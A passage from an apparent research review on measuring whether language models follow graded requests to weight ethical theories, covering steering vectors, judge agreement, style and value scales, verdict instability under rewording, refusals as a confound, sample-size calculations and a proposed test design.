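Unlike Xu and Sun, Shi measured the effect of steering on verdicts. The vector for the type of question shifted the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" about 2.3 times as much as random vectors did. But steering in the same direction made "acceptable" more likely for both types of question, whichever answer was right, so the vector partly controlled how readily the model approved of an act. Shi declines to call the directions deontological or utilitarian, because a model can distinguish two ways of asking a question without adopting a moral theory. The vector also showed no relation to how the models reasoned when the question mentioned neither rules nor outcomes.

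### How far to trust the scores

Xu and Sun's main judge was Qwen3.5-27B, and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 720 of each model's answers. The two judges' Kantian scores correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), and their utilitarian scores correlated somewhat more strongly.

The correlation between judges is low partly because of the choice of answers. Steering in the main experiment, which barely changed the text, must have produced 640 of the 720 answers, given the numbers of vectors, strengths and prompts. When answers are nearly alike, even small disagreements between judges produce a low correlation. The same judges might agree well on whether an answer came from a Kantian or a utilitarian prompt.

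However, the judges also applied different standards. Claude's Kantian scores were lower by 0.26 to 0.39 on average, and its utilitarian scores by 0.04 to 0.11. The teacher case suggests that the main judge scored too high, since it gave 0.83 for Kantian reasoning to an answer that only mentioned honesty, fairness and due process. The rubric was supposed to give no credit for following rules in general. Such high scores also leave little room for an increase. A Kantian vector could raise that answer's score by at most 0.17.

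The main conclusion doesn't depend much on this disagreement. Both judges put every prompt and vector they both scored in the same class. Even a rough judge would notice the large differences that prompting produced, and no judge is needed to identify word-for-word identical answers. But the judges disagreed on whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen, so a tester should rely on the finding that paired vectors had similar effects, not on the direction of those effects. No humans checked the scores, although the main judge passed tests with altered answers. For example, it gave no credit for applying a theory when an answer only named it.

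The small number of situations is another limit. The main experiment had eight, and the 24 added later were used with only one way of building the vectors, at one strength.

The experiment also doesn't show whether steering changes what the model recommends, because Xu and Sun scored only the reasoning. The teacher case couldn't have shown a change anyway, because every version of the answer recommended talking to the student and neither theory is likely to favour falsifying evidence. Where the theories conflict, a vector could in principle change the verdict while barely changing the stated reasons, and this experiment would not detect it.

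### Two scores instead of one scale

A single scale from deontological to utilitarian can't show whether both theories became stronger or weaker together. In the invented example below, the last column is the utilitarian score divided by the sum of the two scores.

| Answer | Kantian score | Utilitarian score | Utilitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| More of both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
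| Less of both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Slightly more utilitarian | 0.5 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Utilitarian instead of Kantian | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |

The first three answers are very different, but they get the same score on the single scale. The fourth answer's utilitarian share is 5 points higher, so it would pass a monotonicity test on the share. But the answer is also more Kantian than before, the opposite of what a user asking for less deontology wants. Any measure that forces the two theories to add up to 100% loses this information, including Yuan and colleagues' label probability and Samway and colleagues' share of reasons.

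Testers who count reasons can avoid this problem by reporting how many belong to each theory, not only the share. Those who use scores can plot a response curve for each theory. As the utilitarian weight rises, the utilitarian score should never fall and the Kantian score should never rise. This test is stricter than monotonicity on a single scale, and it still doesn't require knowing what the scores at 70/30 should be.

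The two scores have no required total. An answer to a 70/30 request could apply both theories fully and base its conclusion on the utilitarian argument, or it could mention each theory briefly in the right proportion. Users may prefer either kind of answer, so a tester should report the total as well as the balance.

### What this means for the calibrated dial

These results appear to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose edits kept Llama's label probability close to the requested weight, but the two studies used different models and methods. Yuan and colleagues edited many layers at once and measured which theory the model named, while Xu and Sun mostly edited one layer and scored the reasoning in free text.

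The dial also moves the activations only along the difference between two directions, rather than adding a utilitarian or a Kantian vector, so anything the two directions share drops out. The finding that paired vectors are interchangeable therefore doesn't apply to it. The closest comparison is steering along the difference at one layer, which recovered between a tenth and four tenths of prompting's effect. Xu and Sun also added vectors at three layers at once, which worked no better than a stronger edit at one layer, but those vectors still contained the shared part.

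One of Yuan and colleagues' results fits the new findings. Calibration became much worse when they applied directions from theory-naming prompts at every branch point. One would expect this if those directions mostly capture a request to apply some theory, although their experiment didn't test that explanation.

The dial could work as reported and still have little direct effect on reasoning. Once the model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", those words influence the justification that follows, much as a short instruction would. The edit might therefore need to control only the label, which would then shape the justification. That would explain why annotators usually found that the justification matched the label.

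To test this, researchers could run the dial at several weights without the required opening and score each answer for both theories. They could also leave the model unedited and begin its answers with the name of either theory. If the unedited model's answers followed the named theory as closely as the dial's answers do, most of the dial's effect on reasoning would come from the one word that names the theory.

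## Graded requests on scales that can be measured: text style, values and personality

Ratings of how utilitarian an answer is depend on the grader, unlike measurements of its length. Researchers have tested graded requests on properties with settled scales, such as length and reading level, and on properties such as personality traits, for which they had to build scales. These experiments show what a tester needs before claiming that a model gave an ethical theory the 70% weight requested.

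### Rewriting a text by a requested amount

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. They used fixed formulas to measure four properties of each text: reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. They rescaled each property so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of their source texts. For reading difficulty, 0 is a US school grade of 2.8 and 1 is a grade of 12.9.

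Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is an arrow from the original text to a target. Chang and colleagues measure three quantities:

- steering error: the straight-line distance between the output and the target
- miscalibration: the part of that error that lies along the arrow, divided by the arrow's length
- orthogonality: the part at right angles to the arrow, divided by the distance the text actually moved

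Orthogonality is the paper's measure of side effects. For example, a user might want to raise a text's reading level from about grade 5 to about grade 10 without making it more formal.

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Target | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The output misses the target by 0.2 on reading difficulty and 0.4 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45. Miscalibration is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, because reading difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.5. In total the text moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and 0.4 of that was the unrequested rise in formality, so orthogonality is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A tester who measured only reading difficulty would find the 0.2 shortfall but miss the 0.4 rise in formality.

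The real requests used words instead of numbers, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Before scoring, the team sorted targets and outputs into the same bands, so missing the exact number did not in itself lower a model's score.

The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each, and every request specified changes to three properties. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for the 70B version. But their side effects were almost as large as those of smaller models.

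Because each request names three properties, that 0.718 may partly reflect changes to those properties in the wrong proportions, rather than side effects in the ordinary sense. If a user asks for equal rises in difficulty and formality and only difficulty rises, orthogonality is 0.71 even though nothing unrequested has changed. Llama tended to raise both when a request mentioned difficulty but not formality, which is clearer evidence of side effects. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this pairing, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that went along with it.

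Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested but did little to reduce side effects. Adding specific editing instructions and dropping an instruction to leave everything else alone cut the 8B model's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Generating several answers and keeping the one closest to the target also helped. With four answers to choose from, the 8B model had a lower median steering error than any larger model had with a single answer (0.404, against 0.429 for GPT-4.1). Each further doubling of the number of answers lowered the error by at most 0.031.

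Chang and colleagues also trained the 8B model by reinforcement learning on an easier task, in which each request changed either reading difficulty or formality. These are averages on new texts:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 answers, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
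| Trained only to reduce side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model's low side effects are misleading. In 13% of cases it returned the source text unchanged, which guarantees zero side effects but ignores the request, much as a flat response curve passes a monotonicity test. Training stopped the copying and cut the steering error by more than half, but average side effects did not fall. Before training, side effects were 0.22 for requests that followed the usual pairing of difficulty and formality and 0.33 for requests that went against it. After training, both were 0.32. The paper counts this as better independent control, but the gap closed mainly because side effects increased for requests that followed the usual pairing.

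Even an exact formula can measure the wrong thing. After training, the model made one news story less formal with phrases such as "totally getting roasted". This filler made the sentences longer, which raised the story's measured reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, though few readers would find that version harder.

The distinction between miscalibration and side effects also applies to ethical theories if the tester scores each theory separately. An unrequested rise in Kantian reasoning would then count as a side effect. The tester can also score anything else that should stay fixed, such as response length or refusal rate.

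A 70/30 weighting doesn't determine what the two scores should be, because they have no required total. One tester could set the target at a utilitarian score of 0.7 and a deontological score of 0.3. Another could just as reasonably choose 1.0 and 0.43, which are in the same proportion, and the two would report different errors for the same answer.

### Ranking answers against anchor texts

No formula measures how strongly a text supports a value such as benevolence. A tester can ask a language model to rate it from −10 to 10, but *VALUEFLOW* found that such ratings depend heavily on the model. For 48% of items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Ranking texts against each other reduced this to 29%, so the researchers built their scale from rankings:

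1. For each of 32 values, they collected up to 10,000 texts and had language models compare them in pairs, choosing the one that supported the value more.
2. They fitted a score to every text. In the statistical model they used, a text with score a beats one with score b with probability e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b). They then stretched the scores to run from −10 to 10.
3. To score a new answer, they took five of these texts, spread along the scale, as anchors. A judge model ranked the answer among them, from most supportive to most opposed.
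4. They repeated this with new anchors, three times in all, and calculated which score for the answer made the three rankings most likely.

An answer that always ranked above an anchor at 2 and below an anchor at 6 would score somewhere between 2 and 6.

The team checked the scale against the judgments of 25 people. Its scores for database texts differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while four language models that rated the texts directly were off by 2.1 to 4.2 points. People and the scale agreed on which of two texts was more supportive 85% of the time. Where they disagreed, the two texts' scores were 2.8 points apart on average, compared with 6.4 where they agreed. A difference of two or three points between two single answers is therefore weak evidence that one is more supportive. When people sorted texts into six levels, the ranking method chose the same level 61% of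 the time and came within one level 87% of the time. Many of the database texts are very short (such as "reporting a cheater in college"), and a 100-word answer that weighs several considerations may be harder to place.

The steering experiments covered ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. The prompts used four levels of request, from strong rejection of a value to strong support. The paper reports how far answers moved from the model's default. It doesn't compare them with a target score, so the results can't show how closely answers match the requested level. Answers from Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the most, and those from Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least.

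For many values, the model followed requests for more better than requests for less. On one set of questions, answers averaged 6.5 for benevolence when the prompt asked for support and −3.3 when it asked for rejection. For conformity the averages were 7.1 and 4.7, so even a request to reject conformity produced answers in favour of it. Asking the model to reject conformity's two components separately, conformity to rules and conformity in personal relations, lowered the score to −1.7. If asking for less deontology fails, a user might do better by naming the duties to set aside.

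Requests that combine values are closer to a 70/30 split. Two similar values added up roughly as requested, but when two values were opposed, one usually dominated. When a prompt set five values at +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the answer, and the negative requests mostly weakened their values without reversing them. The 30% side of a 70/30 request could likewise disappear wherever the two theories conflict. Two models also drifted back towards neutral over a 100-turn conversation after one instruction at the start to strongly value or reject benevolence. A test with only one answer per conversation would not detect this drift.

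The ranking method could work for ethical theories. Experts could write answers to the Saturday question that range from no utilitarian reasoning to only utilitarian reasoning, and a judge could rank new answers among them. The 32 values already include W. D. Ross's duties of fidelity and beneficence, the two considerations in the Saturday question. However, the researchers fitted each value's scale separately, and they warn that scores are comparable only within one value. An answer that scores 6 for beneficence and 3 for fidelity doesn't support beneficence twice as strongly as fidelity, so a tester can't convert the scores into a 67/33 split.

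### Measuring the curve and reading it backwards

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested numerical requests, such as a sycophancy score of 60 out of 100. They trained a small add-on network that edits a model's activations to express a described trait, with a strength setting from 0 to 3. For each of seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and apathy, they collected answers to ten questions at 13 strengths, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve of score against strength and used it to find the strength that should produce a requested score.

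The numbers in this example are invented:

| Strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 5 | 22 | 18 | 45 | 70 |
| Fitted curve | 5 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 70 |

The fitted curve cannot decrease, so the dip from 22 to 18 becomes two values of 20. A request for 40 lies four fifths of the way from 20 to 45, which gives a strength of 1.4. A request for 80 is above the curve's highest value, so the method marks it as unreachable before the test.

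Jin and colleagues tested targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for every trait on ten new questions, which makes 28 requests per model:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable requests | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Reachable, with coherent answers | 19 | 20 | 13 |
| Average error in points | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest error in points | 18.3 | 18.7 | 14.3 |

Qwen followed the sycophancy requests well, with average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Gemma has the lowest average error, but that average excludes half of its requests. A target can be too low to reach as well as too high. The edits only add to a trait, so a model that is cheerful by default can't reach an optimism score of 20.

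The procedure also works with ordinary steering vectors. On three traits in Qwen, it made 9 of 12 requests reachable, with an average error of 8.2 points. A retrained version of the add-on network reached 11 of the 12, with an error of 6.2 points.

All these scores are averages, and single answers can be far from them. In one of the paper's examples, a retrained version of Llama averaged sycophancy scores of 38, 61 and 78 over ten questions when asked for 40, 60 and 80. But its sample answers to one question about smartphones scored nearly the same at all three settings (83, 86 and 84).

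The fitted curve also applies to only one version of one system. After further training of the Qwen network, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Anyone who calibrated a commercial chatbot this way would have to remeasure the curve after each update.

A tester could use the same trick on weights written in a prompt. On the label-based measure, Llama's utilitarian share rose from 37% at 50/50 to 76% at 60/40. A system that silently replaced the user's 70/30 with about 58/42 would therefore produce roughly 70% utilitarian labels. The measure would look calibrated, although the model would respond to each written weight as before. The same adjustment works for any measure that rises steadily with the setting, including a count of the word "welfare" in an answer.

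A different measure would give a different translation. Suppose that, in the same answers, the share of utilitarian *reasons* rose from 45% at 50/50 to only 70% at 100/0. A tester who calibrated on reasons would replace the user's 70/30 with 100/0. Both testers could report an error near zero on their own measure, even though one would send the model a nearly even split and the other would send 100/0. The curves can't show which tester interpreted the user's request correctly.

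Calibrating verdicts can make correct answers wrong. In the earlier set of 60 dilemmas about lies and 40 about killings, perfect averaging with 70/30 weights gives 60% utilitarian verdicts. Raising that to 70% would mean endorsing a quarter of the killings.

Jin and colleagues set the strengths on one group of questions, tested them on another, and reported how many requests were out of reach. A tester of ethical weights should do the same. For ethical theories, the answers to the two pure requests usually limit the range. If a model still draws 40% of its reasons from utilitarianism when asked for pure deontology, a request for 10% utilitarianism and 90% deontology is probably unreachable on that measure, and the tester should report it as unreachable.

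### Training on "80% harmless, 20% helpful"

*Which Preferences to Train On?* trained Llama-2-7B to follow percentages in the prompt. When the prompt is "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", training maximises 0.8 × the harmlessness score + 0.2 × the helpfulness score, with each score coming from a separate reward model. This is the weighted average from the Saturday case, with reward scores in place of choice-worthiness.

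In one test, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. At 100% helpful, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. At 50% helpful and 50% harmless, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. At 100% harmless, it refused to answer. Putting such weights in the prompt had little effect without the training. On a pair of objectives not combined in training, the trained model's answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

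To judge success, the researchers plot the average scores reached at each weight and compare the trade-offs with those of other methods, for example whether another method is more helpful at the same level of harmlessness. Success doesn't mean that an answer is 80% harmless. They note that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs, so going from 70/30 to 80/20 may change a lot or almost nothing. As with choice-worthiness, doubling the scale of one reward model would change the trade-off that 80/20 specifies.

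They rescored every method's answers with reward models that had not been used in training. Their own system stayed ahead, but a rival that had done well with the original reward models scored much worse. A model trained to follow ethical weights would need the same check, with a grader that had not been used to train it.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to match its average rewards to the requested weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3, by penalising it when they are far apart. In a toy task where an agent can catch fish or gather wood, ordinary training on the weighted sum of rewards gave results dominated by one of the two, while their method produced mixtures close to the requested ones. They describe the one-sided results as a failure to follow the weights. However, if fish and wood trade off at a constant rate, collecting only one of them maximises the weighted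 sum, just as averaging leads a donor to give all their money to a single charity.

Setting a target for the results would cause problems when two theories agree. If the target is 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty counts against an answer that earns 0.9 and 0.9, even though that answer does better on both objectives than one that matches the target. The full method also rewards higher scores, which offsets some of this. If the friend releases the user from the promise on Saturday, both theories recommend driving for the food bank, and a model trained this way could lose reward for advice that satisfies them both.

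## How much moral verdicts move when the weights stay fixed

A change in verdicts is evidence that a model followed the requested weights only if it exceeds the change that rewording alone produces. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas with weights of 30/70 and again with 70/30, and 12 of its verdicts change. If 11 verdicts also change when the tester only rewords the 30/70 request, the weights may have had almost no effect.

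The direction of each change matters too. Twelve changes towards the utilitarian verdict are much better evidence than seven towards it and five away, because random flips mostly cancel out. But some rewordings consistently push verdicts in one direction, so their effects don't cancel out.

### The same story in other words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this background movement. It uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the forum that also supplied Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others, all from 2025 or earlier, judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, producing 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict intact in every one.

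| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence, such as a claim that friends support the narrator | 10.8% |
| First-person rewrite without forum slang | 21.3% |
| Third-person rewrite | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
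| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

The last three rows, which concern the answer format, come from 100 unedited posts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as noise because the models' verdicts varied across three identical runs on 8.3% of posts, but that figure overstates the comparable noise. It counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of those runs. If a model switches between two verdicts on a post, a fourth identical run would differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as the first three disagree. The comparable noise level is therefore about 3% to 6%, so even a remark about the weather probably has a small effect. The first-person and third-person rewrites also came with different answer labels, so their flip rates combine two changes.

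Flips from trivial edits went in both directions about equally. Other changes had a consistent direction:

- A sentence saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.
- A sentence in which narrators defended themselves also raised it, by 1.9 points.
- First-person and third-person rewrites moved blame from one party to both or neither.
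- Changes of answer format cleared a previously blamed narrator 1,715 times and blamed a previously cleared one 395 times.

The last imbalance may partly come from the sample. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's answers in the original format. Narrators were therefore at fault in half of the sample, far more often than on the forum as a whole, so random changes would tend to move verdicts back towards the usual pattern.

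That sample contained 1,200 texts, most of them rewritten, and the four models judged each in three formats, giving 14,400 answers. Verdicts matched 67.6% of the time between two structured formats but only 35.7% of the time across all three formats. The third format appears to be the one without instructions, which explains most of the drop. On the 100 unedited posts, verdicts matched across three structured formats about 65% of the time.

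Without instructions, 21% of answers contained no verdict, and another model had to infer verdicts from the other answers. In a check of 59 answers, its classifications matched one human annotator's 48% of the time and a second annotator's 56% of the time, while the two annotators matched each other 68% of the time. Some of the mismatches between formats are therefore probably classification errors.

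Verdicts on ordinary posts would also agree more often than those in this sample did, because most common are verdicts against the other person, and these flipped 9% of the time under rewording. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time. The higher agreement on ordinary posts would help a weight test little, because the test needs dilemmas on which utilitarians and deontologists disagree, and those are likely to be contested.

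### When a missing verdict looks like a moral view

GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to give utilitarian answers to the trolley problem depended on the wording of the question. These are Himmelreich's results for 100 answers to each of four wordings:

| Question | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?", problem only named | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 |
| "Should I pull the lever?", problem described | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
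| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 0 |

Himmelreich attributes the missing verdicts in the first row to the advisory phrase "Should I". But the second row contains the same phrase, so the cause seems to be the phrase combined with a problem that the prompt names but doesn't describe. In the last row, which comes from the paper's supplement, GPT-4o refused none of the questions and still said no most of the time, so refusals aren't the only reason it can look less utilitarian.

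The utilitarian share in the first row also depends on how the tester scores the 69 answers without a verdict. The share is 14% if the tester counts every answer except "yes" as deontological, 45% (14 ÷ 31) if the tester drops the 69, and 83% if all 69 would have been utilitarian. The safest report gives separate counts for utilitarian verdicts, deontological verdicts and answers without a verdict, along with the range from 14% to 83%.

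In a weight test, the refusal rate may change with the weight. Suppose a model responds to 100 dilemmas at each weight. With a 30% utilitarian weight, it gives 30 utilitarian and 70 deontological verdicts. With a 70% utilitarian weight, it gives 42 utilitarian verdicts, 18 deontological verdicts and 40 refusals. Utilitarian verdicts rise from 30% to 42% of all responses, but from 30% to 70% of verdicts, which appears to match the requested weights exactly. If the model refused the dilemmas in which the utilitarian option harms someone, however, the 70% comes from an easier set. The tester should plot refusals as a separate curve and also compare verdicts on only the dilemmas the model answered at both weights.

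Testers also need a fixed definition of a refusal. Many of GPT-4o's answers began with an apology and then discussed the problem at length. In Himmelreich's larger run of 1,000 answers, refusals made up 13.7% or 43.6% depending on how he classified such answers. Testers should also keep constant how strongly the prompt insists on an answer, since *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tend to refuse more often when a prompt doesn't force a response.

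The word "yes" can cause a similar mistake. GPT-4o-mini said yes to pulling the lever in all 100 answers. When Himmelreich reversed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still said yes 91 times.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several such habits by varying the question, the order of the options and the labels across 20 dilemmas and ten recent models. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, almost all of it due to the word "yes" or "no" and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased when Huang reversed the question and the option order, but it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the labels were A and B. Swapping the order of the options is therefore necessary, but it does not control for all of these habits.

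Huang addressed this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a second model record it. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. That is far higher than the agreement on the forum posts, probably because Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses of action.

### Repeated answers and newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared instant and thinking modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode and chose one of six theory labels for its reasoning.

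| Scenarios affected, out of 100 | Verdict | Theory label |
|---|---|---|
| Varied over three identical requests | 0–7 | 4–22 |
| Majority answer changed with the mode | 1–9 | 9–19 |

Labels were less stable than verdicts in both comparisons, partly because models chose from six labels but only two verdicts. A tester therefore needs to measure noise separately for labels and verdicts. Much of the label change between modes could be ordinary variation, since labels varied on up to 22 scenarios even when nothing had changed.

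Three answers are also too few to reveal moderate variation. A model that gives one verdict 90% of the time will give the same verdict all three times in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³). In addition, three of the five models ran with their randomness setting at zero.

Madur's models gave the same verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 reworded pairs. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found far more movement in nine models of similar age. Their three scenarios each cast the model as an agent, such as a support assistant deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, with 100 answers to each combination. With the stakes held fixed, rewording changed how often a model gave a particular verdict by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap above 50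 points in at least one case.

The choice of dilemmas probably explains much of the difference. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios in instant mode, whereas Libert and colleagues designed their dilemmas so that both options were defensible. But rewording doesn't always have a large effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases that two AI judges had approved as equivalent, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models.

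Libert and colleagues found orderly trends when they averaged over the wordings, which is their most useful result for a weight test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the average never reversed direction, though a flat line also scores 1. The same design would work with five weights in place of the five levels of stakes.

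### How many answers a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for sampling error. If the true share of utilitarian verdicts is p and the tester collects n independent answers, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true share is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for 100 answers and 2.1 for 495, the number of posts in Yuan and colleagues' test. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so 100 answers can't reliably distinguish 70% from 63%.

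Distinguishing two settings takes more answers, because both have sampling error. Suppose the true shares are 60% and 70%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers per setting is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

The standard test for two proportions uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 356 answers per setting, or about 3,900 for eleven settings.

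Using the same dilemmas at both weights can reduce this number considerably. The tester then looks at how many verdicts flip in each direction, and Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives these sample sizes for the same net rise of 10 points:

| Flips towards utilitarianism | Flips away from it | Dilemmas needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 71 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 20% | 10% | 228 |
| 28% | 18% | 353 |

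The last row shows what unrelated answers would produce, so pairing gains nothing there. Rewording and repetition cause most flips in the wrong direction, and a tester who reduces these flips needs fewer dilemmas.

All these figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to the same dilemma are correlated. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same item. If moral verdicts had a correlation of 0.59, ten answers to each of 50 dilemmas would give only as much information as about 79 independent answers (500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.59)). Adding new dilemmas is therefore more useful than collecting the same number of extra answers to existing ones.

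Collecting more answers to the same prompt doesn't remove the error that comes from its wording. Suppose five wordings of a 70/30 request give utilitarian shares of 55%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 85%, with 100 answers each. Pooling the 500 answers gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Treating the five wordings as a sample of the possible ones gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Extra answers to those five wordings would barely reduce it.

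In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In one of them, a safety benchmark, wording hardly mattered and the choice of AI judge was the largest source of error. Testers who grade reasons instead of verdicts should therefore vary the judge as well.

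### A design for the test

A reasonable test could use 200 dilemmas, 150 on which the theories disagree and 50 on which they agree, for the unanimity check. The utilitarian weights would be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Each request would come in 20 versions, combining five wordings, both orders of the theories and both orders of the options. Collecting one answer for each dilemma, weight and version would produce 28,000 answers. The model would state its decision in its own words, and two other models would record it.

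If the tester uses the same 20 versions at every weight, any constant effect of a wording cancels out when the weights are compared. The orders need swapping because they can affect verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas.

If the options include a compromise, the test must also keep any criteria in the instructions constant. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) tested 12 models, and all of them chose compromises and other alternatives less often when the prompt no longer mentioned ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict.

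The control would be a pair of weights on something irrelevant to the verdict, such as 70% British and 30% American spelling. Every prompt would contain both the theory weights and the spelling weights, so that only the numbers differ. In the main runs, spelling would stay at 50/50 while the theory weights vary. In the control runs, the theories would stay at 50/50, where verdicts are probably easiest to change, and spelling would change from 30/70 to 70/30. If the share of utilitarian verdicts rises by 34 points when the theory weights change and by 6 when the spelling weights change, only about 28 points are evidence that the model follows the theory weights. The control runs would add 8,000 answers.

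Running one 70/30 version five times on each dilemma would add 1,000 answers and measure how much verdicts vary when nothing changes. All 37,000 answers would cost around $370 at the price of Madur's experiment, about $30 for 3,000 answers, though prices differ between models.

The tester should run all the weights in random order over the same period. GPT-4o's rate of utilitarian answers to the first trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although Himmelreich used the same prompt and model version. A tester who ran 30/70 weights one week and 70/30 the next could mistake this kind of drift for an effect of the weights.

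Before collecting any answers, the tester should publish the combination rule and the response curve it predicts for these dilemmas. The plan should also define a refusal, list the grounds for excluding a dilemma, and give the smallest difference between weights that will count as an effect. Himmelreich recommends registering methods in advance because small changes to a prompt can alter the results, which tempts researchers to report the version they like. A tester who has already seen the curve could likewise pick whichever combination rule fits it.
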